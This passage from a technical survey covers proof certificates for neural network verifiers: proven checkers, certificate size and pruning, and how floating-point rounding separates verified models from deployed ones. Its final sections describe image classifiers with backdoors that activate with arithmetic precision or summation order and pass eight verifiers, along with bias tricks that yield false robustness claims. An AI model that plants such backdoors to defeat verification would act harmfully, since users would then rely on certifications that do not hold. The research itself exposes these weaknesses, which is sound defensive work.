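The lemma printed in the paper mistakenly gives z an upper bound of 0 in the active branch, where the code has a lower bound of 0. The lemma as printed would be false, because z = 1, f = 1 and a = 0 would fit neither branch. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because Imandra checked the code and not the text of the paper. A reader of an ordinary written proof would have had to notice the mistake and work out whether the program had it too.

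### What the theorem guarantees

The leaf lemma shows that an accepted leaf has no solution. The split lemma shows that if both branches of a split have no solution, their parent has none either. Applying the split lemma repeatedly from the leaves up to the root proves the soundness theorem.

The theorem applies to any equations, bounds, ReLU constraints and tree. If the checker accepts them, no list of real numbers of the right length satisfies all the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints at once. The proof assumes that the query is well formed, meaning each equation has a coefficient for every variable and both lists of bounds are as long as the list of variables. It also assumes that the splits match the query's constraints. The program tests these conditions before it accepts a certificate, so the user doesn't have to.

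The theorem applies only to certificates the checker accepts, so a program that rejected everything would also satisfy it. Researchers still have to test whether the checker accepts valid certificates.

The theorem also doesn't cover errors in reading the file. Marabou writes the query and the tree to the same file, and the theorem applies to the query in that file, including its precomputed bounds, so somebody still has to check that this query is the one they meant to ask.

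### The cost in time

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on a network that predicts vehicle collisions and on a controller for robot navigation. They left out 17 certificates from the first benchmark and 33 from the second because each was 5 megabytes or larger.

| | Collision avoidance | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU neurons | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates checked | 276 | 180 |
| Mean solving time (seconds) | 5.40 | 5.62 |
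| Mean checking time, C++ (seconds) | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Mean checking time, Imandra (seconds) | 24.64 | 26.72 |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. The test shows that the Imandra checker accepts real certificates from Marabou, but exact arithmetic and the proof didn't change the outcome in any of these cases. In 2023 the researchers planned to look for certificates that the C++ checker handles incorrectly because of rounding.

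The Imandra checker took about 900 times as long as the C++ checker on one benchmark and about 8,000 times as long on the other. Checking is normally faster than finding the answer, but here it took more than four times as long as Marabou needed to find it, even on small networks. The gap between the checkers was smaller in the 2023 test on ACAS Xu, where an early version of the Imandra checker, converted to OCaml and compiled, was about 150 times slower than the C++ program but finished every example in less than 40 minutes.

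The researchers suspect two main causes, one of which is exact arithmetic. A processor can multiply two floating-point numbers in a single step, but the exact product of a 64-bit multiplier and a 32-bit weight can have 77 significant binary digits, so software has to calculate it in pieces.

The other cause is that the checker stores its data in lists. To reach the 900th entry of a list, a program has to step through the 899 before it. The lists also store every zero, although fewer than 3% of the coefficients are nonzero in an ACAS Xu query with 605 equations and 910 variables. Storing the bounds as polynomials is even more wasteful, because each of the 1,820 bounds becomes a list of 911 numbers, at most two of them nonzero. In 2023 the researchers also tried a faster version that used a search tree to store only the nonzero entries, but they built the proof on lists because lists were easier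 to reason about. If they now proved that the faster version always gives the same answers as the list version, they could use it instead and would probably recover much of the lost time.

These times don't include the extra work caused by leaving out bound lemmas. The researchers have implemented the lemmas in Imandra but haven't proved that code sound, so they turned off the corresponding bound tightening in Marabou for the test. Marabou then has to reach the same conclusions by splitting. The toy query of Isac and colleagues needs no splits with bound lemmas and at least one without them. On larger networks, the extra splits can multiply, and Desmartin and colleagues describe the lemmas as essential for scaling.

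Extending the theorem to bound lemmas looks feasible, because each ReLU rule can be proved in a line or two and Farkas vectors can prove the bound that triggers it. Until the theorem is extended, users have to choose between certificates that it covers and certificates that Marabou can produce for harder queries.

### TorchLean

The Imandra theorem covers splits and Farkas vectors but not the bound propagation that faster verifiers use. TorchLean covers some bound propagation in Lean, a theorem prover that checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. TorchLean also addresses the mismatch between the network that runs and the network in the query.

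In TorchLean, each network is a graph of operations, and each operation has a mathematical definition in Lean. George and colleagues use the same graph to run the network, compute its bounds and check certificates. A wrong padding rule could still make the graph differ from what the programmer intended, but the bounds and the network's definition would refer to the same function.

For intervals, the soundness proof handles one operation at a time. If a ReLU's input lies between l and u, its output lies between max(0, l) and max(0, u). Once each operation has a proven rule like this, applying the rules in order from the graph's inputs to its outputs proves that the final interval contains every possible output. CROWN's linear bounds need a proof that each relaxation contains its operation, and George and colleagues have proved this for only some operations.

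For stronger bounds, TorchLean relies on an external solver that nobody has to trust. The solver exports its ranges, lines and slopes, and a Lean program recomputes the bounds and compares them. The goal is a theorem which guarantees that a property holds for the graph whenever the program accepts a certificate for it. The parts of the system are at different stages:

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
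|---|---|
| Meaning of the graph | Defined in Lean |
| Interval and CROWN bounds | Proven for a selection of operations |
| Translation from a TorchLean program to the graph | Proven for a restricted class of programs |
| Checking of exported bounds | A program that runs, with a proven core |
| Full α,β-CROWN search inside Lean | In progress |
| Agreement with graphics processors and hardware arithmetic | Assumed or tested |

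The output of a program written in Lean is not necessarily a Lean theorem. George and colleagues call their results on handwritten-digit queries "Lean-verified", but the results depend on a Python script that converted the ONNX and VNN-LIB files and on Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the kernel can't reason about.

They also checked a simple linear classifier for digits, with 64 inputs and no hidden layers. It classified 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of them, in an average of 0.032 milliseconds each. This shows that the process works from start to finish, but a linear classifier has no ReLUs, so the test leaves out the hard part of verification.

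TorchLean includes a version of 32-bit floating-point arithmetic that the kernel can check proofs about. George and colleagues defined it bit by bit and proved that its basic operations round correctly, except in cases such as overflow. But it is extremely slow. In an experiment on training a neural controller, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and 1,212 seconds with this arithmetic.

### Replaying Alethe proofs in Isabelle

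PICID's certificates allow a different use of theorem provers, because some provers can replay proofs in the Alethe format. Isabelle, which also has a small kernel, does this by translating each step of the certificate into steps of its own logic. Nobody has to prove a checker correct, because the kernel rejects any step that is mistranslated.

In the toy network, for example, Isabelle would repeat the calculation behind b₁ ≥ 0 using theorems about real numbers. The user ends up with an Isabelle theorem stating that the query has no solution. This theorem could become part of a larger proof, such as one about the brakes of a car that the network controls.

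Replaying is likely to be much slower than running Carcara, because each arithmetic step becomes many small steps of logic. Carcara already takes nearly two minutes on average for PICID's ACAS Xu certificates. Isabelle users mostly replay SMT proofs of individual steps in a larger argument, and replaying a certificate with thousands of leaves is a far bigger task. A hole would also stop the replay until somebody supplied the missing proof.

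Desmartin and colleagues list Isabelle, ACL2, Lean, PVS and Rocq (formerly Coq) as other provers that could support a checker like the one in Imandra. Researchers have already proved versions of the Farkas lemma in Isabelle, Rocq and ACL2, so a new checker would mainly need proofs about the query format and the splits. Isabelle also has tools by Achim Brucker and Amy Stell for importing neural networks and proving properties of them.

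### Proving the method once

A mature verifier is too large to prove correct directly, but two projects have made such a proof manageable by limiting what it covers.

#### Checking the mathematics of a verifier

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) presents ProveSound, a system that automatically verifies the mathematical rules of verifiers based on abstract interpretation, but not their code. Developers usually prove these rules sound by hand, which takes expertise and has to be repeated for each new method. With ProveSound, the developer writes the rules in a small language, ConstraintFlow, and an SMT solver searches for a case in which a rule gives a false bound.

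For example, one rule bounds a ReLU's output f from above by a line, f ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where l < 0 < u and the input z lies between l and u. The solver searches for values of l, u and z that put max(0, z) above the line. None exist, so the rule is sound. If the developer forgot a term and wrote f ≤ uz/(u − l), the solver could return l = −1, u = 2 and z = 2, for which the faulty rule gives f ≤ 4/3 but the ReLU outputs 2.

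The rule involves only one neuron and its input, so the result holds wherever that neuron sits in a network. Singh and colleagues therefore give the solver only the neurons that a rule refers to, with unknown values and bounds, instead of a whole network. For operations that combine many neurons, such as weighted sums, they choose a maximum number of inputs, so the proof covers networks of any depth but only operations with up to that many inputs.

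A backward pass is harder to verify because the number of substitutions depends on the network's depth. The developer must supply a statement that remains true throughout, for example that the current expression is never greater than the neuron's value. The solver then proves that the statement is true at the start and that each substitution preserves it. If the statement is too weak, the solver may fail to verify a sound rule.

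This method can catch a mathematical mistake before anyone uses the verifier. But it doesn't show that auto_LiRPA, the bound propagation library behind α,β-CROWN, implements the rules correctly. Singh and colleagues explain that such libraries are too large and complex for ordinary program verifiers. The rules also assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, while the libraries round. A user who needs assurance about a particular verdict would still want a certificate.

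#### A robustness certifier in Dafny

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) did verify the code, but for a much simpler method. They used Dafny, a programming language that comes with a program verifier. Their certifier uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance and doesn't search.

For each pair of classes, the method uses a Lipschitz bound L, which limits how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input moves. If the input moves by at most ε, the difference changes by at most εL. A classification is therefore robust if the winning score exceeds every other score by more than ε times the corresponding L.

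To compute L, the program finds the operator norm of each layer before the last, which is the most that the layer's weights can stretch the distance between two points. It can ignore ReLUs because they never increase the distance. The program multiplies these norms together, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows of weights in the last layer. If a network has one hidden layer with norm 2, and the output rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then L = 2√2, or about 2.83. Scores of 5 and 1 differ by 4, so the classification is robust for any ε up to 1.41.

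Klas Leino and colleagues had invented this approach and published a program for it. While preparing their verified version, Tobler and colleagues found serious errors in that program:

- It could compute Lipschitz bounds that were far too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which doesn't change the classifications. The program then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. For 8,682 of the images that it had called robust, the researchers found a small change that altered the classification.
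- It declared any output robust if all the scores were equal, although the smallest change could then alter the classification.
- Floating-point rounding could make it compute a Lipschitz bound of exactly 0 for networks with very small weights.

They also found a design flaw that could make the program underestimate operator norms. The program estimated each norm by repeatedly applying the weights to a random vector and measuring how much the final vector stretched. No vector can stretch by more than the operator norm, so this estimate approaches the norm from below. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches the norm from above, and proved that their code always returns an upper bound. The code uses exact fractions. To keep them short, it cuts numbers off after 16 decimal places and adds a proven limit on the resulting error.

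The verified program was almost as precise as the original. On a digit classifier with 1,024 hidden neurons, it certified 95.74% of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original. Attacks succeeded on enough images to show that the true share of robust images is at most 1.72 percentage points higher. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 20 minutes for a classifier of clothing images and hours for one trained on CIFAR-10, but the program does this only once per network. It then takes about 8 milliseconds per image, and the user needs no certificate.

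These results depend on the tested networks having been trained to have small Lipschitz bounds. For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' norms usually gives a bound too large to be useful. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.7% of the images correctly, and 35.95% both correctly and robustly at ε = 0.141. The program also doesn't support convolutions or biases, and it can't verify safety properties like those of ACAS Xu.

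### What each route leaves trusted

Proving the checker correct moves some of the trust from the checker's code to the software that checked the proof and the software that runs the code.

| Route | What the proof covers | What a user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Imandra checker | The checking function | Imandra, the conversion to OCaml and its compiler, the arithmetic library, the file reader |
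| TorchLean | Bound rules for some operations | Lean's kernel and, for results from compiled programs, its compiler, its floating-point arithmetic and the file converter |
| Alethe proof replayed in Isabelle | Each step of one certificate | Isabelle's kernel and the translation of the query |
| ProveSound | The mathematical rules | The SMT solver, ProveSound's own code and the verifier's implementation of the rules |
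| Dafny certifier | The whole certifier | Dafny, its SMT solver and compiler, the arithmetic library and several assumed facts |

Provers differ in how much of their code can produce a false theorem. In Lean and Isabelle, a bug in a proof-search tool is harmless as long as the kernel rejects the faulty result. Imandra relies heavily on automation that chooses its own inductions and simplifications. Its published proof of the Farkas lemma ends with a message that simplification reduced the claim to "true". Unless another program rechecks that simplification, a user has to trust the code that performed it.

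The SMT solvers behind ProveSound and Dafny raise the same problem as neural network verifiers. A rule is sound if the solver finds no counterexample, so the user relies on the solver's UNSAT verdict. SMT solvers are more mature than neural network verifiers, and some can produce proofs, but the user has to request and check them.

Assumed facts need to be checked separately because a prover accepts them without proof. Tobler and colleagues assume three standard linear algebra results, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. All three are true, but if someone had mistyped one, Dafny could have "proved" a false bound. A reviewer can find such assumptions by searching the source code, and should do so before relying on any machine-checked proof.

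The proof also applies to the checker's source code, while the computer runs a compiled program. The Imandra checker can run inside the prover, but for speed the 2023 version was converted to OCaml and then compiled. An error in the conversion tool or the compiler could change what the checker accepts. The exact arithmetic comes from an OCaml library called Zarith, which the soundness theorem doesn't cover. For small certificates, Lean's kernel can instead evaluate a checker directly. The result is then a theorem, and the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, but this is much slower and doesn't work with built-in floating-point numbers.

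These remaining risks are small when errors are accidental. A prover bug would matter only if it hid a mistake in the checker and a faulty certificate then triggered that mistake. Compilers and arithmetic libraries also have many other users, who are likely to notice serious errors. The file reader deserves more suspicion because it is specific to these certificates and has few users. If a supplier has a motive to cheat, the customer should read the query from their own files, because forging a query would be much easier than producing a certificate that exploits a compiler bug.

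## How large certificates become and how to shrink them

A checker is of little use if certificates are too large to store or take too long to check. Marabou's certificates can fill a computer's memory even for the small ACAS Xu networks. Developers can shrink certificates considerably, but nobody can guarantee a short one for every query.

### Why no format can guarantee short certificates

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has evidence whose size and checking time grow at most polynomially with the size of the question. Here the evidence is the violating input. "Complete" means that a program can translate any other question in NP into a verification query in polynomial time.

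The opposite question, whether the property holds, belongs to coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" has short evidence. An UNSAT certificate is evidence for a "yes", and the definition of coNP does not guarantee that short evidence for a "yes" exists.

If every UNSAT query had a short certificate, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. The SAT ReLU benchmark shows how to turn a logical formula into a network and a query that is UNSAT exactly when the formula has no solution. A short certificate for that query would therefore be short evidence that the formula has no solution. Since every question in coNP translates into one about whether such a formula has no solution, every question in coNP would also be in NP. Isac and colleagues drew the same conclusion.

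The argument is about whether short certificates exist, so it holds however good the verifier or format is. But it applies only to the worst cases and doesn't predict the size of a certificate for any particular network, which has to be measured.

### What fills the file

In Marabou's format, every leaf and every bound lemma has a vector with one number per equation. The size of the certificate is therefore roughly

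(leaves + lemmas) × equations × bytes per number.

Certificates in the 2022 test on ACAS Xu had about 12,900 leaves on average. With 605 equations and 8 bytes per number, a vector takes about 4.8 kilobytes, so the leaves of an average certificate take about 62 megabytes. That is more than a thousand times the size of the network, whose 13,000 or so weights fit in about 53 kilobytes. (The 2022 format had between 305 and 605 equations, depending on the splits, so the true figure for the leaves could be lower.)

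The case splits take up almost no space. A tree with 12,900 leaves has 12,899 splits, and each split needs only two bytes to identify one of 300 neurons, for a total of about 26 kilobytes. But each split adds a leaf, and each leaf needs a vector. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) therefore lists the number of splits as a main influence on size, and warns that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks.

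The estimate leaves out the lemmas. In their 2025 paper on shrinking certificates, Isac and colleagues counted an average of 302,021 vectors per ACAS Xu certificate, about 23 times the number of leaves in the estimate. The two tests used different versions of Marabou and different queries, but most of those vectors must have belonged to lemmas. If each vector took 4.8 kilobytes, the average certificate would be about 1.5 gigabytes.

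Actual files can be much smaller because many of the numbers are zero. A lemma about a neuron in the first layer may need only that neuron's own equation, in which case its vector has one nonzero entry out of 605. Storing only the nonzero entries, each with its position, takes about 12 bytes per entry, so a vector with 30 nonzero entries takes about 360 bytes instead of 4,840.

The published file sizes are for smaller networks. In the test of the Imandra checker, 180 of the 213 robot-navigation certificates were smaller than 5 megabytes. For that benchmark, the formula gives about 14 megabytes, using 67 equations and the 2025 average of 25,550 vectors per certificate. The certificates in the Imandra test contained no lemmas, which probably explains much of the difference. A few very large certificates could also have raised that average.

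Writing numbers as text usually makes a file longer. The 32-bit number closest to 0.1 takes 4 bytes in memory, but 18 characters as an exact fraction (13421773/134217728) and 29 as an exact decimal. Multiplying and adding such numbers produces longer ones. PICID's certificates contain more of these long numbers than Marabou's because Alethe also needs multipliers for the bounds.

### Tracing which lemmas a contradiction uses

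The method in the 2025 paper finds the lemmas that a proof doesn't need. After the search refutes a leaf, the method works backwards to identify which lemmas the refutation used.

The toy network from the first section is enough to show how. Its equations are b₁ = x₁ − x₂, b₂ = −2f₁ and y = f₂. The query asks whether y can lie between 0.25 and 0.5 when x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. Suppose the verifier records three lemmas:

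- Lemma 1: f₁ ≤ 4, because b₁ ≤ 3 + 1 = 4
- Lemma 2: f₁ ≥ 1, because b₁ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1
- Lemma 3: f₂ ≤ 0, because b₂ ≤ −2·1 = −2

The contradiction comes from the equation f₂ − y = 0, whose left-hand side is at most 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The certificate contains four vectors, one for each lemma and one for the contradiction.

In f₂ − y, the coefficient of f₂ is positive and that of y is negative, so the calculation uses the upper bound of f₂ and the lower bound of y. The query supplies the bound on y, and lemma 3 supplies the bound on f₂. Lemma 3 uses the lower bound of f₁ from lemma 2, which uses only the input ranges. Nothing uses lemma 1, so the verifier can delete it.

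The method then looks for lemmas that the proof uses but could do without. Lemma 3 needs b₂ ≤ 0, and the current bound is b₂ ≤ −2, which leaves a margin of 2. Without lemma 2, the lower bound of f₁ would drop from 1 to 0, which holds for every ReLU output. The upper bound of b₂ would then rise by 2 to 0, which is still enough for lemma 3, so the verifier can delete lemma 2 as well.

Lemma 3 cannot be removed, because without it the best upper bound on f₂ is 0.5, and f₂ − y could be as large as 0.25. The final certificate has two vectors instead of four.

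A lemma's contribution to a calculation is the amount by which it tightened a variable's bound, multiplied by the size of that variable's coefficient. The verifier removes the lemmas with the smallest contributions first and stops before the total removed exceeds the margin. This removes as many lemmas as possible from each calculation, but it doesn't always give the smallest certificate.

For example, suppose a calculation has a margin of 1 and uses two lemmas, with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. Either lemma can be removed, but not both. If another part of the proof needs the first lemma anyway, removing it from this calculation doesn't make the proof smaller. The verifier therefore skips lemmas it already has to keep and removes the second one. Isac and colleagues also tried a variant that starts with the lemmas that depend on the most other lemmas, since removing one of these may make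 several others unnecessary.

The printed algorithm allows removals that use up the margin exactly. This is fine for a lemma, as in the example, but at a leaf the largest value would become 0, which isn't a contradiction, so an implementation needs to leave some margin at leaves. The mistake can't make a false claim pass, because the checker would reject that leaf. For the same reason, users don't have to trust the code that shrinks the certificate.

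The method keeps each vector fixed and only removes lemmas, so it can miss simpler proofs. In the paper's example, the output is y = f₂ + 2f₃ and a violation requires y ≤ −1. The paper's vector combines two equations and initially depends on a lemma. But the output equation alone proves the contradiction without any lemma, because f₂ and f₃ can't be negative. The researchers suggest adjusting the vectors as future work.

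A producer could also use the margin to shorten the numbers, by rounding multipliers to a few digits and keeping the rounded vector if it still passes the check. In an earlier example, a vector with the multiplier −1.999 instead of −2 still refuted its leaf comfortably.

### What the method saves

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. The table shows the results of tracing the lemmas and then removing the smallest contributions. Each arrow separates the average before from the average after.

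| Benchmark | Neurons per network | Vectors per certificate | Checking time (seconds) | Change in verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 | +11% |
| CERSYVE | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,284 | 13.8 → 2.6 | +7% |
| CORA (digit classifier) | 1,750 | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 | +24% |
| MaxLeaky (wine classifier) | 112 | 55,343 → 34,852 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −2% |
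| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,017 | 0.32 → 0.11 | +5% |
| SAFENLP | 128 | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +2% |

The certificates shrank by 37% to 82%. Tracing alone achieved most of the reduction, including 80% on ACAS Xu. The paper's conclusion calls the effect of tracing "an order of magnitude", but the largest reduction in the table, with both steps, is less than sixfold. The variant that considers dependencies across the whole proof gave similar results except on CORA, where it removed 77% of the vectors instead of 82%.

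The number of vectors does not predict checking time well. CORA's original certificates had one sixth as many vectors as those for ACAS Xu, but took about 25 times as long to check, or about 150 times as long per vector. One reason is that the network is larger. It has 1,750 neurons and 784 inputs, which makes the table of coefficients almost 40 times as large as for ACAS Xu. Checking is also faster when a vector is mostly zeros, because the checker has less to add up. The researchers suspect that their method tends to keep the sparser lemmas, which would explain why checking time sometimes fell by more than the number of vectors.

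Some users will care more about the memory savings than the shorter checks. Once the search has finished the part of the tree where a lemma applies, Marabou can delete the lemma if no refutation used it. On ACAS Xu, tracing alone eliminated all 57 memory failures and raised the number of UNSAT verdicts from 82 to 107. Adding the second step made the certificates slightly smaller, but for reasons the paper doesn't explain, 11 queries ran out of memory and the number of UNSAT verdicts fell to 104.

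The benefit was smaller on other benchmarks. On SAFENLP, with only 2 gigabytes of memory, the two steps together reduced the number of queries that ran out of memory from 272 to 208. On MaxLeaky, they made almost no difference to the number of solved queries. Marabou also has to record a proof while it works on queries that turn out to be SAT, because the answer isn't known in advance. In the robot-navigation benchmark, 2,126 of the 2,340 queries were SAT, so no one would check most of what it recorded.

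A verifier can reduce the number of leaves only by searching better, for example with clause learning, because removing lemmas doesn't reduce it. In a plain search tree, a verifier may have to prove the same contradiction separately in many branches, whereas PICID can prove a clause once and use it in all of them. Its developers expect to make parallel proofs smaller still by letting workers share clauses along with their proofs.

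### Checking time compared with solving time

The table below lists average times from the tests described so far. The tests used different machines, time limits and sets of queries, so times from different tests can't be compared directly. The ratio within a row is more informative.

| Verifier and checker | Benchmark | Neurons | Solving (seconds) | Checking (seconds) | Checking ÷ solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
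| Marabou, C++ checker | ACAS Xu | 300 | 266 | 66 | 0.25 |
| The same, with fewer lemmas | ACAS Xu | 300 | 295 | 8 | 0.03 |
| Marabou, C++ checker | CORA | 1,750 | 1,278 | 1,633 | 1.3 |
| The same, with fewer lemmas | CORA | 1,750 | 1,583 | 266 | 0.17 |
| Marabou, Imandra checker | Collision avoidance | 137 | 5.4 | 24.6 | 4.6 |
| Marabou, Imandra checker | Robot navigation | 32 | 5.6 | 26.7 | 4.8 |
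| Marabou, Carcara | ACAS Xu | 300 | 647 | 566 | 0.88 |
| PICID, Carcara | ACAS Xu | 300 | 256 | 173 | 0.68 |
| PICID, Carcara | MNIST_FC | 512 or 1,024 | 58 | 9 | 0.16 |
| NeuralSAT, APTPchecker | Image classifiers | 64–3,920 | Under 1,000 in total | (included) | – |

The solving times in the first two rows also include some SAT queries. The last row covers the 363 of 400 problems that finished within the limit. Isac and colleagues give different times and certificate counts in different versions of the PICID paper, which is why the Carcara rows don't match the earlier results.

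Checking was usually faster than solving, but CORA's certificates took longer to check than to produce until the researchers removed the unnecessary lemmas. These averages exclude queries that exceeded the time or memory limit, and those queries are likely to have the largest certificates.

A slow check can still be worthwhile if the claim is important and the network rarely changes. A developer who retrains a network every day has less use for a certificate that takes a day to check.

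### The largest networks so far

The largest networks with checked certificates in these tests are those of Duong and colleagues, with up to 3,920 neurons and 1.7 million parameters. Each network had 25 queries, and at most 23 queries failed in total for each type of network, so even the largest network must have had some confirmed verdicts, although those confirmations rely on Gurobi.

The networks get smaller as the checks become more demanding. Among certificates that record the arithmetic at every leaf, CORA's cover the largest network, with 1,750 neurons, but CORA's checker uses floating point. Carcara, which uses exact fractions, has checked certificates for networks with up to 1,024 neurons. Isac and colleagues left the largest MNIST_FC architecture, which has six layers of 256 neurons, out of PICID's evaluation. The proven Imandra checker has checked certificates for networks with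 up to 137 neurons.

Verifiers that don't produce certificates have handled far larger networks. VNN-COMP has included queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters and 13.6 million ReLU neurons, and leading tools have verified some of these queries. VGG-16 has about 80 times as many parameters and almost 3,500 times as many neurons as the largest network with a checked certificate. In Marabou's format, a single vector for VGG-16 would have about 27 million entries and take more than 200 megabytes if it stored every zero.

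These ratios exaggerate the gap somewhat, because size is only part of what makes a query hard. Many of the VGG-16 queries allow only a few pixels to change, which leaves most neurons with a fixed phase. NeuralSAT and PICID can be compared on the same networks in ACAS Xu, where NeuralSAT returned 135 UNSAT verdicts and Carcara accepted certificates for 96 of the verdicts from PICID's parallel version.

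## From the certified model to the deployed network

If the constraints match the network file and a proven checker accepts the certificate, the user has a theorem about a function on real numbers. But the deployed program rounds after almost every addition and multiplication, so it computes a different function, which the theorem doesn't cover. The difference is tiny for most networks, but it can change the classification of an input near a decision boundary, and someone who controls the weights can make it large.

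### Rounding and the order of a sum

In 32-bit floating point, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, which is 16,777,216. The result of a longer sum therefore depends on the order of its terms:

- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216
- (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 = 16,777,218

Even for ordinary numbers, the way additions are grouped can slightly change a floating-point result. In 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

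Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds of terms, and the person deploying the network rarely chooses the order in which they are added. A simple program on an ordinary processor adds the terms one after another. A graphics processor divides them among many threads and then adds the partial sums. Libraries also choose different routines for arrays of different sizes, so classifying ten images at once instead of one can change the order. *TAO* (2025) lists two more causes: merging several operations into one step, and variation in how the hardware schedules its work. Scheduling variation can make two runs on the same machine differ.

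Some fast methods change the calculations as well as their order. Winograd convolution uses fewer multiplications by combining inputs and weights in advance, so its intermediate numbers differ and its rounding errors are usually larger.

### Violating inputs for verified networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for inputs that violate a verifier's claims on real software. They trained two small convolutional networks to resist attacks, one on handwritten digits (MNIST) and one on small photographs (CIFAR-10). The verifier was MIPVerify, and the allowed change per pixel was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. For each image, they took three steps:

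1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust. Darkening it by less than another ten-millionth would have changed the verdict.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the input in the allowed region where the correct class had almost its smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that input, and kept those that reduced the lead when the network actually ran.

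The experiment ran the network with five convolution routines available in PyTorch, a machine learning library. Testing each routine on 32 images from each of two datasets gave 320 cases, and the search found a violating input in 82 of them.

| Convolution routine | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default | 3 | 12 |
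| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The overall success rate of 26% doesn't estimate how often verified claims fail on ordinary images, because the researchers moved each image to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept. Some of the verdicts may also have been wrong for the real-number model, because MIPVerify's optimizer rounds too.

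A verifier with looser bounds is harder to exploit this way. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones. To exploit it, Jia and Rinard had to design the network as well. They set one neuron's bias so that the neuron is barely inactive in exact arithmetic. CROWN verified the network as robust, but rounding activated the neuron and changed the classification with all five routines.

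### Networks that detect where they are running

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior depends on the machine that runs them. They started with an MNIST classifier and added a neuron that computes the same sum for every image. The result depends on the precision or order of the calculation. The network classifies normally for some results, but for others a backdoor shifts the scores by one position, so almost every answer is wrong.

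One network contains a backdoor that depends on the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The sum is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic and 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, where the backdoor activates. The network's accuracy is 98.11% at 64 bits and 0.11% at 32 bits.

Three other networks, Order1, Order2 and Order3, detect the order in which the terms of a sum are added. The researchers ran them in eight environments, combining two libraries (PyTorch and Flux), two types of processor, and batches of one or ten images. With PyTorch on the same graphics processor, Order1 was 0.11% accurate in batches of one image and 98.11% accurate in batches of ten.

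They then ran eight verifiers on the networks with the first 100 MNIST test images. A verifier passed if it reported none of the images as robust.

| Backdoor | Where it activated | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit arithmetic | All eight |
| Order1 | 5 of 8 environments | None |
| Order2 | 1 of 8 environments | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order3 | 0 of 8 environments | All eight |

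(The other four verifiers were DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono. For the 32-bit version of β-CROWN, the researchers used a backdoor that activates at 64 bits.)

The Order3 result is weaker evidence than the others, since its backdoor never activated in practice. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still detect it, because nobody can easily list every order that a complex system might use.

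DeepPoly and DeepZ round their bounds safely, but this guarantees only that the bounds contain the result of exact arithmetic. Suppose a verifier computes (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 in 32-bit interval arithmetic. No step needs rounding, so both bounds are 16,777,218. A device that starts with the large number and adds each 1 separately gets 16,777,216, which is outside the bounds, because each addition rounds back down. Trying every order is impractical for a sum with hundreds of terms, and finding the order with the smallest result is suspected to be NP-hard.

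They conclude that a verifier can be sound for the theoretical model but not for the deployed network, and that no verifier they know of is sound for both. They expect a practical solution to need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, and they don't propose a verifier that is sound for both. They acknowledge that the very large weights in their backdoors are easy to spot, although an attacker could spread them over several layers.

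### Why exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't help

Suppose the correct class has the score 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ and the only other class has the score 0.5. An exact certificate can prove that the correct class wins, because 1 is greater than 0.5. A 32-bit device that adds from left to right gets 0 for the first score and chooses the other class. The certificate is still correct, and a proven checker would accept it again.

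In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested this on the formally verified Dafny certifier from an earlier section, which uses exact fractions. He found violating inputs for all three of its image classifiers, but they involved changes of only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002 in Euclidean distance, around images he had moved close to a decision boundary. He found none when he searched around ordinary test images at the distances users care about.

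Murray then added a bias of 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and gave the output layer biases that cancel the effect. In exact arithmetic, the scores hardly change. On a 32-bit device, the large numbers cause large rounding errors, which remain after the biases cancel. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes, with biases of 3,000,000 and 4,000,000, produced 204 false claims of robustness for a classifier of clothing images and 370 for one trained on CIFAR-10.

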